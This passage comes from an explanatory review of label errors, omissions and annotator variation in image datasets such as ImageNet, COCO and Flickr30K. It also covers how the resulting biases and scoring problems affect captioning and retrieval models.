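Omissions also affect how researchers score captioning software. In the Flickr30K photograph of three police officers, if none of the five annotators had mentioned the large metal pole in front of them, a system that correctly mentioned it would get no credit for doing so. Under the precision measure that Chen and colleagues analysed, the extra word would lower the system's score, just as it would if there were no pole.

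## How many labels in image datasets are wrong or missing?

An annotator writing a free description can leave things out without making a mistake, but other annotation tasks require a correct label or a complete set of labels, which researchers can check against the images. When a later check disagrees with a label, the first annotator may have made a factual mistake, the checkers may have followed a different rule, or the image may be ambiguous. Published error rates usually include all three kinds of disagreement.

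### Wrong labels in ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one class of object. Researchers have compared recognition software on its 1,000-class version since 2012. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in that version's validation set, which most researchers use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the images contained more than one class, and 3.8% contained none of the 1,000 classes.

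The 12% of images with wrong labels includes the 3.8% (1,886 images) that show none of the dataset's classes, so no label could be right. Another 2,763 show a single class that differs from the label, and 1,387 show several classes, none of which matches the label. The label is correct but incomplete in a further 15,279 images, such as one of a barbershop that also shows a television and a wall clock.

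Many of these problems come from how ImageNet's creators collected the labels. They searched for pictures of each class, then asked crowdworkers to verify that each picture showed that class. If the search term was "computer mouse" and the picture showed a whole desk, an annotator could truthfully confirm the mouse, although "computer keyboard" would have been just as correct. The class names came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and often didn't match the pictures. The "tiger cat" class, for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

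Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and sorted the classes into 97 related groups, so that the same person would compare similar snakes or terriers. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its images, consulted reference works and wrote a definition of each class based on the images. The annotators then drew boxes around the objects and named them, with optional suggestions from two recognition programs. The researchers also gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to see whether their answers matched.

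Annotators kept finding questions that the team's rules did not cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team had expected to write reliable rules in advance because earlier studies had already described ImageNet's faults. At first, annotators had to label every visible object. Some zoomed in on things a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The team then told annotators to label only objects that stand out at first viewing.

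Volkov and colleagues conclude that one pass can't be enough at this scale, because annotators discover gaps in the rules only as they work and must then recheck the images they have finished. They also found evidence of ordinary mistakes. On a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators adopted its answer about half the time. A second round was still under way at publication, but the researchers expected only minor changes.

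#### Earlier audits

Three earlier audits, all from 2020, also allowed several labels per image: *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* by Shankar and colleagues, *Are we done with ImageNet?* by Beyer and colleagues, and *From ImageNet to image classification* by Tsipras and colleagues. Volkov and colleagues give counts for each audit, which readers can use to calculate comparable rates.

| Audit | Images | Original label rejected, or no valid class | More than one class |
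|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 4.5% | 18.3% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 12.1% | 33.3% |

The audits covered different selections of images, but even the two that covered the whole validation set produced different results. The 12% therefore depends on one careful set of rules, and another careful team could get a somewhat different number. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high share of images with several classes to first asking for every object.

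A fourth audit, *Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks* (2021) by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, covered 5,440 of the validation images. It rejected the label or found no valid class for 2,289 of them. That is 4.6% of the validation set, which is a minimum because the audit did not check the other images.

The new labels raise some models' measured accuracy much more than others'. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the original labelling habits, including the mistakes. Where an image shows one class and the original label names another, GPT-5.4 gave the new label 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%.

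### Missing objects in COCO and other detection datasets

For object detection, annotators draw a box around every object from a fixed list of categories. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators do this again for two datasets of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC, and two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. For COCO, they covered only the 5,000 validation images.

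Penquitt and colleagues split the annotation work into small tasks and paid a company in India for 5,000 hours of it. Three annotators in turn marked every possible object of one category with a dot, each adding what the previous ones had missed. Two annotators then drew or corrected a box for each dot, and at least eleven chose a category for each box. The researchers kept the votes as probabilities and counted an object only if one category had more than half the votes. Experts also searched for missed objects and removed duplicates. For most of Cityscapes, annotators only added objects to the existing labels.

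| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Change | Visible objects missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The last two columns come from experts who reviewed 500 or 600 images per dataset.

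The original annotators seldom chose the wrong category. In COCO, Penquitt and colleagues found 254 such errors, compared with 7,736 badly placed boxes and 16,219 objects with no box at all. Many of the objects without boxes are small. Only 2,685 of the 16,219 were at least 40 pixels tall and had a category probability of at least 80%.

The new labels are incomplete too, even though the process was designed to find everything. In COCO, 3,057 of the original boxes had no counterpart among the new ones, and reviewers judged that 2,037 of these contained real objects.

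#### How much of the increase is a change of rules?

KITTI's creators marked some regions as "don't care" and deliberately left the objects there unlabelled. Penquitt and colleagues labelled them. Of the 22,710 objects they count as missing from KITTI, 16,060 (71%) lie in these regions, so most of the missing labels result from a difference in labelling rules.

COCO's rules allowed annotators to draw a single box around a crowd of people or a pile of fruit. The new annotators boxed each item, and the number of labeled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and the number of labeled books from 1,161 to 3,218. Penquitt and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the increase to crowd boxes but give no figure.

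The expert review found that the old labels covered 87% of visible objects and the new ones 94%. That should have raised the number of labeled objects by about 8%, but it rose by 40%. The paper does not explain the difference. The experts may have treated a crowd box as covering everything inside it, or their sample may have had fewer crowded scenes.

Other estimates for COCO vary just as widely. Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, cite an earlier estimate that about 5% of COCO's images lack a label for some object. Their software added labels for more than 200,000 small objects. This is weaker evidence than the 2026 count because people did not relabel the images by hand.

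Software also misses many of the errors that people find. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) tested error-finding programs on the pedestrians in the KITTI dataset, at least 18% of whom had missing or inaccurate labels. Even the best programs missed up to 66% of the errors.

### Can COCO's labels show whether a caption is right?

Researchers often treat COCO's 80 categories as a record of what each picture contains. Misra and colleagues did so to measure what descriptions omit, and others do so to test whether a model's output includes objects that aren't in the picture. The 40% increase overstates the problem for these uses, because they usually depend only on whether a category appears in the image. A bowl with one labelled carrot and nine unlabelled ones therefore causes no error. Errors occur when every example of a category in an image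 is unlabelled. If the only clock in a picture is a small, unlabelled one on the wall, a model's correct mention of it is counted as an error.

*RePOPE* (2025) measured how label errors affect POPE, a common test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image. POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels. After relabelling the images, *RePOPE* found that errors were more common in some parts of the test than in others, and that the ranking of models shifted notably. Penquitt and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ranking of object detectors stayed largely the same on the new COCO labels, although the score of one leading detector, Grounding DINO, fell from 56.9 to 52.1.

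A COCO label is therefore reasonable evidence that an object is present, but a missing label is weaker evidence that a small object is absent. A caption that mentions an unlabelled object may be correct, so it should be checked against the picture. Missing labels probably also make the omission rates of Misra and colleagues too low, since people who write descriptions are unlikely to mention many of the small objects that the labellers overlooked.

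### Captions that fit but count as wrong

Captions serve as labels in retrieval tests, where software must find the photograph that matches a caption or a caption that matches a photograph. According to *ELIP* (2025), the usual tests have 5,000 images and 25,010 captions for COCO, and 1,000 images and 5,000 captions for Flickr30K. The main score, Recall@1, is the share of searches in which the top result is correct. A result counts as correct only if an annotator wrote that caption for that photograph. Given "The man is playing tennis on the court", software that returns a photograph of a different tennis player gets no credit, even if the caption fits that photograph too.

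Image-caption datasets often leave matching pairs unmarked. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave each image in COCO's validation set the caption of a similar image and had two annotators judge 400 of the new pairs. They estimate that both annotators would call the caption wrong in 61% of all the new pairs, at least one would in 66%, and neither would in about a third. Both annotators also rejected 3 of 50 of COCO's original pairs.

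Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Crisscrossed Captions*, added human judgements for some of the matches between images and captions that were missing from COCO. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, found many more. The test set has 125 million possible pairs, too many to check by hand, so they used five retrieval models to select the best matches for 1,333 captions and 1,261 images. Annotators judged 43,200 of the selected pairs and accepted about half. With the earlier additions included, a caption matched 8.5 images on average instead of one, and an image matched 17.9 captions instead of five. The true numbers may be higher, since annotators only judged pairs that at least one model had selected.

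Chun and colleagues then rescored 25 models, all from 2022 or earlier. The additions from 2020 did not change the Recall@1 ranking, but the larger set did. On the original labels, the largest CLIP model scored 46.4% and an older model called PCME scored 38.0%. On the corrected labels, PCME scored 74.8% and the CLIP model 72.2%. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.65. This is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 83% of pairs kept their order.

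The correlation fell to 0.39 when Chun and colleagues also replaced Recall@1 with a measure that rewards finding all the matches. Much of the reshuffling they report therefore comes from the new measure rather than the corrected labels. PCME may also have had an advantage, because a version of it was one of the five models used to propose pairs.

More recent evidence suggests that unmarked matches lower every model's score but barely change the ranking. Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, ran 100 searches in each direction on COCO with six models and had OpenAI's o3 judge the results. The top result was correct for 22% to 69% of searches by the benchmark's labels, and for 40% to 93% by o3's judgments. Each model scored 10 to 28 percentage points higher with o3's judgments. In each direction, only one pair of neighbouring models changed places,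 and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Many of the remaining errors were real, since o3 also rejected at least 7% of every model's top results.

Some researchers now check their results against the corrected labels. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) does this for a new retrieval method and finds that the improvement persists. But *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026), which uses Flickr30K, still counts a photograph as correct only if an annotator wrote the caption for it.

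### Errors, conventions and real ambiguity

More information can correct an error of fact. Volkov and colleagues changed one ImageNet label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two snakes look nearly identical to a non-expert, so more votes from ordinary crowdworkers would probably not have helped.

Differences in labelling conventions have to be settled by a rule. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing the errors of detection software, sorts faulty COCO labels into missing crowd markings, bad annotations and ambiguous cases. The ambiguous cases include action figures that annotators did not label as people. These are clearly toys, and the only question is whether a toy person counts as a "person". Volkov and colleagues label such objects and tag them as imitations, so that each user of the data can decide whether to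 count them.

Retrieval tests also need a rule for how closely a caption must fit an image. Chun and colleagues accepted pairs that annotators called partly right. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) describes a Flickr8K task whose instructions allowed minor details to be wrong. Beňová and colleagues accepted a pair only if the caption could fully describe the image. Annotators following a looser rule will find more unmarked matches in the same data.

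Some pictures are ambiguous even when the labeling rule is clear. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of people with white cream on their skin. In one, a festival-like background and stripes on the face suggest body paint. In the other, a woman is wearing a bikini on a beach, which suggests sunscreen. They acknowledge that either interpretation could apply to both pictures. Annotators have to guess from context, much as they do when they label a man with crossed arms as somebody's boss.

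Annotators' votes give a rough idea of how common such cases are. Penquitt and colleagues collected 56,067 boxes for COCO, and two or more categories tied for first place in 350 of them (0.6%). But about 8% of the boxes were left out of the final count because no category had more than half of the votes or annotators could not assign one. Some of those boxes may contain things that are not on COCO's list of categories.

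Agreement among annotators can also hide ambiguity. Showing the annotators a suggested category with each box raised that category's average share of the votes for kitchen objects by 16.8 percentage points compared with a test without suggestions. A statistical correction reduced the difference to 7.2 points.

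## Does it matter who the annotators are?

The annotators who described Flickr8K's photographs had to live in the United States, so habits such as marking race could be peculiar to Americans. If they are, hiring other people would change the data. Researchers have tested this by comparing how speakers of different languages describe the same photographs, and by checking whether annotators from different groups answer the same question differently.

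### The same photographs in English, German and Dutch

Van Miltenburg and colleagues took 1,014 Flickr30K photographs that already had five English and five German descriptions each. They paid annotators in the Netherlands to write five Dutch descriptions of each photograph, using a task modelled on the earlier tasks.

Annotators mentioned ethnicity in English, Dutch and German. They used words such as "black", "dark-skinned" and "Chinese" for people who were not white, often when those people wore traditional dress, as with a group of South-East Asian dancers. Dutch and German annotators called someone white only to distinguish that person from someone of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English descriptions follow the same pattern, with five exceptions.

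Annotators in all three languages also made unwarranted inferences, calling an older woman in one photograph the grandmother and often taking women with infants to be the mothers.

Negations also appeared in all three languages, as in the Dutch description "Woman slices a bun without looking(!)". Van Miltenburg and colleagues found 27 in English, 20 in German and 11 in Dutch. They concluded that the rates were about the same, but if they were, a spread this wide would occur only about 4% of the time. The English descriptions are longer (12.5 words on average, compared with 8.8 in German and 10.3 in Dutch), which could explain the gap between English and German but not the low Dutch count. Annotators working in different languages also seldom used negations for the same pictures. Only one photograph, of a man with two prosthetic legs, prompted a negation in all three languages.

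#### What local knowledge changes

The descriptions differed most clearly in how specific they were. One photograph shows the back of a street organ in a Dutch shopping street. All five Dutch annotators and two of the Germans recognised it, while the Americans wrote "yellow truck" or "unusual looking vehicle". When describing a man in a Denver Broncos shirt, two Americans named the football team and three wrote that he was "tailgating", or having a meal in the car park before a game. No Dutch or German annotator named the team, and neither language has a word for tailgating.

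Annotators also misidentified unfamiliar sports. At least one Dutch annotator mistook American football for rugby in all seven pictures of it, and at least one American described rugby as soccer or football in all three pictures of rugby.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues chose these cases after looking through the photographs, so the cases don't show how often local knowledge matters. Nationality is also only a rough guide to what someone knows. The researchers expected Europeans to recognise the Tuileries Garden in Paris, but only Dutch annotators placed the scene in Paris, and no German did.

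#### Is white the default everywhere?

The United States, Germany and the Netherlands are all mostly white, so this comparison can't show whether annotators treat white people as the default or leave out whatever is usual where they live. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite two earlier studies that suggest the second explanation. In one, English-speaking annotators described a woman taking a photograph as Asian, while Chinese annotators called her middle-aged. In the other, Japanese annotators called COCO's scenes "foreign" or "overseas" so often that the researchers banned such words.

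This evidence is thin, since it consists of one photograph and a pilot study. It also conflicts with Otterbacher and colleagues' finding that annotators in India seldom mentioned that a face was white. The default may depend on what people see in films, advertising and online photographs as well as on who lives around them, but none of these studies tested that.

### What speakers of different languages mention

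Three related languages are a narrow sample. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) compared captions in seven languages: English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The captions came from Crossmodal-3600, which has 3,600 photographs from around the world captioned in 36 languages. Its annotators all received the same instructions.

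Ye and colleagues translated the captions into English with GPT-4 and used software to convert each one into a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For each photograph, they merged the lists from several captions, counting repeated items once. If speakers of all languages mentioned the same things, captions in three languages would yield no more items than captions in one. They also ran a smaller study in which ten Americans and ten Japanese people described 30 other photographs.

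| | Captions in one language | Captions in three languages | Increase | Increase in the smaller study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 2.98 | 4.35 | 46.0% | 8.4% |
| Relations | 1.77 | 2.94 | 66.1% | 7.7% |
| Attributes | 1.78 | 2.97 | 66.8% | 6.5% |

The large increases probably overstate the effect of language. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, report that Crossmodal-3600 had only two annotators per language. Captions in three languages therefore come from at least three people, compared with at most two for a single language, and an extra person would add something even in the same language.

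The smaller study avoids this problem because it added either Japanese captions or more English captions to a set of English ones and compared the results. Its increases of 6.5% to 8.4% are a better guide to the effect of language, at least for English and Japanese, although they come from only 20 people.

#### Which things they mention

Berger and Ponti studied which things in a photograph speakers of different languages mention. They used 31 of the languages in Crossmodal-3600, leaving out five for which automatic translation was poor. Software found the things mentioned in each translated caption, and the researchers checked by hand which of 25 broad categories, such as people, clothing and sky, each photograph contained. They could then calculate the share of captions that mentioned a category when the photograph contained it.

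Annotators made many of the same choices about what to mention in all the languages. On average, they mentioned animals 69% of the time, food 67% and people 66%, but bags only 11% and jewellery 7%. The languages differed most in how often annotators mentioned the sky, plants and mountains, which are usually in the background.

Speakers of languages from nearby places made somewhat more similar choices about what to mention. Differences in what people mentioned had a correlation of 0.34 with geographical distance and 0.26 with distance between language families, so the two distances separately account for about 12% and 7% of the variation. With two annotators per language, some of the remaining variation is probably personal taste.

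For English and Japanese, Berger and Ponti could use many more annotators, because about 2,100 Japanese people had written new captions for COCO's photographs. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often as the English ones and body parts 1.51 times as often. The English captions mentioned kitchen utensils 1.43 times as often and buildings 1.42 times as often.

But the two groups had different instructions. Only COCO's annotators had to leave out unimportant details, which might include a shirt. The Japanese captions in Crossmodal-3600 also mentioned clothing more often, by a factor of 3.78, even though its annotators all had the same instructions. This makes a real difference more likely, but its size is still uncertain.

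Annotations depended on the photographs as well as the annotators. In all 31 languages, annotators mentioned more things in photographs taken in Japan than in those taken in English-speaking places.

A more recent study, *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language Using Only Visual Grounding* (2026), compared English and Hindi captions of the same images and found that only 22% of the words in the English captions had a match in the Hindi ones. Machine-written English captions matched those of English annotators for 50% of words. The study doesn't give the figure for two groups of English annotators, which would show how much of the gap between English and Hindi is ordinary variation between people.

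#### What models gain from captions in several languages

Ye and colleagues trained GIT, a captioning model, on captions of about 1,800 photographs from one language at a time, translated into English. They scored its output with SPICE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely two sets of captions agree on objects, attributes and relations. A model trained on Japanese captions written by Google's software scored 0.266 against Japanese captions from the same software, while a model trained on the software's English captions scored 0.229 against those Japanese captions. Human captions produced the same pattern, so models learn what speakers of a particular language tend to mention.

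Training on a mixture of all seven languages made the results more even but not clearly better. Against a mixed set of the software's captions, the model trained on the mixture scored 0.244 and the one trained only on French scored 0.246. With human captions, the mixture model came second in five of the seven languages, each time behind the model trained on that language.

*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports gains on a much larger scale. Adding translated captions from non-English web pages raised accuracy by 2.0% on ImageNet and by 4.2% on GeoDE, a test set of photographs from around the world. The increase was largest for Africa, at 5.5%. But the captions came with their own photographs, which also gave the models more varied pictures, so the gains can't be credited to how people describe things. The translated captions also added little of the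 information about position and time that English captions lack.

### Do fixed questions depend less on the annotator?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether annotators' race or gender affected the labels they gave people in COCO. Of the annotators, 77.1% were white and 63.2% were men, so a difference between groups could have skewed the data. The researchers compared answers from pairs of annotators who had judged the same person. If each group judged people differently, pairs from different groups would disagree more than pairs from the same group.

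Annotators of the same race or gender disagreed about as much as annotators of different races or genders. On the six-step skin tone scale, annotators of the same race differed by an average of 0.870 of a step, and annotators of different races by 0.857. For gender, the average difference was 0.109 for pairs of the same gender and 0.112 for mixed pairs. Zhao and colleagues concluded that other annotators would have given similar labels.

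This test could miss a small difference. If disagreements follow a bell curve and one group judged everyone's skin a quarter of a step darker than another group did, the average disagreement between them would rise by only about 0.02. A difference of half a step would raise it by about 0.09, which the test should have detected. Zhao and colleagues' screening with test images may also have removed some annotators who saw skin tone differently.

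Other studies of skin tone disagree about whether the annotator matters. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found no significant effect of annotators' skin tone among 165 people in the United States, though few of them had dark skin. But *Is a Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Campbell, Keith and colleagues, 2020) found that raters' race, gender and contact with other racial groups affected how they judged photographs, whichever of three scales they used.

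Khan, Nguyen and colleagues recruited similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters for *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales...*. Black raters saw more variation in skin tone among Black people than the other raters did. Yet the average ratings on one scale correlated at 0.97 with lightness measured from the photographs. Raters can therefore differ somewhat by group and still put people in nearly the same order.

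The largest effect comes from in-person interviews. *Just Skin Deep?* (Hannon and DeFina, 2014) found that white interviewers were about three times as likely as African American ones to classify African American respondents as dark, even with a colour guide. An interviewer who has just talked with someone has more information than a photograph provides, so the figure may not apply to image labels.

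#### Why the form of the question matters

Annotators are likely to differ less when they answer fixed questions than when they write free descriptions. Someone who describes a street scene has to decide whether to mention a person's skin tone, and marking means making that decision differently for different people. Zhao and colleagues made the decision for their annotators by asking about everyone's skin tone. Their annotators also chose from a short list, so they didn't need special knowledge or vocabulary, such as the word for a street organ, and they could answer "unsure" instead of guessing. A direct test would have the same people describe photographs and then answer questions about them, but none of these studies did this.

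Even with a fixed list of answers, who the annotators are can matter if the question asks for a social judgement. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, rate how harmful they found AI-generated images on a five-point scale. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman gave the higher rating with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and white raters, the probability was 0.57.

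These differences are modest, but they don't seem to come only from images about the raters' own group. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), the difference between non-white and white annotators stayed almost the same without the 200 images about race or nationality. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on text annotators, finds that identity matters for judgements such as whether a comment is toxic, but has no consistent effect on tasks such as rating how similar two words are.

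### Would a more varied workforce cancel stereotypes?

A varied workforce can offset errors that go in opposite directions in different groups. If annotators in one country judge a person's skin one step too light and annotators in another judge it one step too dark, the average is correct. But if the first group's answers are half a step too dark and the second group's are one and a half steps too dark, the average is one step too dark, and hiring more people from either country won't correct it.

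*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) provides a real example of the first case. Trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines judged the skin tone of 19 people from photographs, using a ten-step scale. Annotators within each country agreed closely, but the countries differed significantly. For 18 of the 19 people, the median of all the answers was within one step of the judgement of the scale's creator. Each country's median was also less than one step away on average, so pooling the countries' answers may have added little accuracy.

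Descriptions are harder to correct this way because nobody averages them. A Dutch annotator can improve a set of five captions by adding "street organ", but the description "yellow truck" stays in the data. Similarly, adding annotators who don't guess that a man is somebody's boss makes that guess rarer but doesn't remove it. Such guesses don't become rarer if the new annotators share the habit, as the German and Dutch annotators did when they called a woman the grandmother.

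Recruiting varied annotators can also be slow. Van Miltenburg and colleagues took 116 days to collect about 10,000 Dutch descriptions from 72 people, and excluded another 60 people, some of whom had apparently submitted machine translations.

Finally, annotators don't control much of what goes into a dataset. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers and engineers. They found that clients' categories and instructions strongly shaped the labels, and they argue that research has paid too much attention to annotators' personal views. They chose companies with clear hierarchies, so their finding probably applies less to crowdworkers who write their own sentences, but it does apply to fixed questions, which give more influence to whoever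 writes them. Zhao and colleagues offered only "male", "female" and "unsure", so different annotators could not have produced any other gender label.

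## Do models repeat the annotators' stereotypes?

A model trained on skewed data can produce output that is even more skewed, which researchers call bias amplification. In the best-known example, *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported that cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men in the training data, and 68% more likely in the model's output.

These percentages are the differences, in percentage points, between the shares of women and men. In the training data, about 67% of the people cooking were women and 33% were men. In the model's output, 84% were women and 16% men. Women therefore went from twice as common as men to about five times as common.

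Zhao and colleagues gave each activity a bias score, which is the share of its participants who belong to one gender:

b(activity, woman) = count(activity, woman) / [count(activity, woman) + count(activity, man)]

Amplification is how much this score rises from the training labels to the model's predictions for new images, measured for whichever gender the training data favours. Cooking was an extreme case, at about 17 points. The average over 212 activities was 5.0 points, and only 46% of them showed any amplification. For objects in COCO, the average was 3.6 points.

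A model can amplify a skew simply by choosing the more likely answer when it is unsure. Suppose two thirds of the pictured cooks are women, and a model recognises the gender in half of the pictures and answers "woman" for the rest. It will answer "woman" 83% of the time, close to the 84% that the researchers observed.

### Photographs or descriptions?

The cooking figure could arise even if every picture was labelled correctly. It comes from imSitu, a dataset of photographs labelled with an activity and with who or what takes part in it. If two thirds of the cooks in the photographs are women, accurate labels will give the same 67%, and the skew would come from which photographs the researchers collected. Annotators could add to it by labelling someone hard to make out at a stove as a woman, but the 2017 study can't separate the two sources.

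The COCO figure mixes them even more, because the researchers took each person's gender from the descriptions, where one annotator's guess can decide the label. To test whether models pick up annotators' habits, we need evidence about wording choices that the photograph doesn't settle.

Bhargava found one such habit in COCO's training descriptions. Of the 6,282 that contain both a word for one man and a word for one woman, 3,153 (50%) join them in a phrase such as "a man and a woman". Bhargava then ran a 2018 captioning model on COCO's validation images. Of the resulting captions, 95 mentioned both a man and a woman, and 89 of these (94%) used the phrase.

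Word order is even better evidence, since a photograph doesn't determine who is mentioned first. Annotators put the woman first in 385 descriptions, or 11% of those that joined the two words in this way. The model never did, and its other six captions mentioned the man and the woman separately. Three of those six were nearly identical to "a man on a motorcycle with a woman on the back", although in one of the pictures the woman was sitting in front.

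This is partly because of how captioning models generate text. A model that always writes the likeliest sentence can repeat a habit in nearly every relevant caption, even if only half of the annotators share it. This also reduces accuracy somewhat, since the model wrote "a man and a woman" even for pairs of people who were not clearly one of each.

An early word can also influence the rest of the caption, because the model chose each word partly based on the words before it. Most captions begin with the person. In the training descriptions, "suit" follows "a man in a" in 433 of 2,658 cases. The model wrote "a man in a suit and tie" for a man in a bathroom, a man with a laptop and a man with a phone, none of whom was wearing either. Bhargava reports that when women wore suits, the model did not mention the suits.

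### Race and the range of descriptions

Models did not repeat all of the annotators' habits. In their 2021 study of race in COCO, Dora Zhao and colleagues (Jieyu Zhao led the cooking study) also examined captions by six models trained on COCO. Five never used a racial word. The sixth, a then-recent design called Transformer, produced more than 10,000 captions, of which 2 used racial words and 12 used cultural ones such as "mexican".

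Most of these 14 captions were not copied from the annotators, since no annotator had used a racial or cultural word for 10 of the images, but 14 captions are too few to establish a trend. One caption described a group of people as "indians" and another mentioned a Mexican restaurant, and neither fitted the picture. All three newer models also produced some offensive language, though no slurs.

The models' captions leave out race largely because annotators rarely mentioned it, using a racial word for only 0.54% of people who appear Black. Zhao and colleagues argue that rarity can't be the whole explanation, because "Japanese" occurs 69 times in the training descriptions but never in the captions of one newer model, AoANet. The similarly rare "uncooked" and "soaked" appear in its captions two and six times. With counts this low, the difference could easily be due to chance, or more of the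 validation images may have suited the word "soaked".

The models also reduced some other differences between descriptions of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The gap in how positive the wording was shrank from 0.015 among annotators to between 0.003 and 0.010, mostly because the models' captions were more neutral. A program that guessed the group from a summary of the sentence's meaning did little better than chance on the models' captions (52% to 56%), compared with 69% on the annotators'. Guessing from individual words worked slightly better on the models' captions (63% to 68%) than on the annotators' (62%), but only the highest score, AoANet's, differs from the annotators' by more than the margins of error. As with the annotators' descriptions, those words may reflect differences between the photographs.

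Neutral captions leave out many of the details that people mention when they describe someone. For the 2020 follow-up on how people are described, van Miltenburg sorted the words that modified a person in captions generated by nine systems from 2016 and 2017 for 40,504 COCO images. People use 40 kinds of modifier, such as height, mood and hair colour. No system used more than 13, and seven of the nine used only three to five. All nine mentioned age and build, but only one mentioned height.

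The few remaining modifiers were unevenly distributed. The systems described almost only women and children as attractive, and gave hair colour only for women. The one system that mentioned ethnicity did so only for Asian people. This looks like marking, although van Miltenburg calls the statistics preliminary and does not report how many captions each pattern is based on.

The comparison with people also exaggerates how much the systems lost. Most of the 40 kinds come from descriptions in the Flickr30K and Visual Genome datasets, but the systems learned from COCO, so some kinds may have been rare or absent in their training data.

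### From gender to objects, or from objects to gender

A model that often produces the caption "a woman with a knife" may tend to mention a knife when a photograph shows a woman, or to label a person as a woman when the photograph shows a knife. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) introduced a measure that separates these two tendencies. It compares a model's captions with annotators' descriptions of the same photographs, so the choice of test images can't explain differences between them.

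For the first direction, from gender to objects, the researchers replace words such as "man" and "she" with a blank. They then train a program to guess the person's gender from the rest of the sentence. The more often it succeeds, the more the remaining words depend on gender. For the second direction, they blank out the objects instead and have the program guess those. They do this separately for the human descriptions and the model's captions and combine the results, *H* and *M*, into a score:

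score = (*M* − *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score means that the model's captions are more biased than the annotators'. Because the program processes whole sentences, it can detect differences that a count of genders and objects would miss. Nair and colleagues tested this with sets of COCO descriptions in which equal numbers of men and women appeared with a bed, but more of the men were lying down and more of the women were sitting. The older counting measures showed no bias in these sets.

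Nair and colleagues then scored 13 captioning models. From gender to objects, all 13 scored between −0.76 and −0.09. From objects to gender, eight scored above zero, with a maximum of 0.27. They conclude that the models chose objects more fairly than annotators did, but that most were more biased when they inferred gender from objects.

The first conclusion is weaker because the formula for that direction multiplies the program's accuracy by how often the captions name the object. A model that simply mentions fewer knives would therefore seem less biased.

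An experiment with one of the models, BLIP, supports the second conclusion. Nair and colleagues covered more and more of the people in the photographs but left the annotators' descriptions unchanged. BLIP's score from objects to gender rose from 0.10 with the original photographs to 0.33 when a box hid each person in the foreground. We would expect this if models rely on the surroundings when the person is hidden, as annotators seem to do.

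Three of the 13 models had not been trained on COCO's descriptions, and all three scored below zero in the objects-to-gender direction. Eight of the ten that had been trained on them scored above zero. If the five negative scores were distributed at random among the 13 models, the chance of all three getting one would be about 3.5%. This is consistent with the positive scores coming from training on COCO, but the three models also differ from most of the others in design and in the rest of their training data. One of the three, LLaVA, dates from 2023, so these results don't describe current models.

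### Newer models and examples in the prompt

Newer models make few gender errors on COCO. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, from September 2026, tested six open models on 2,130 COCO images, each showing one person, half of them men and half women. A caption counted as an error if it gave the wrong gender or mentioned both. Error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and by less than one point for five of the six models.

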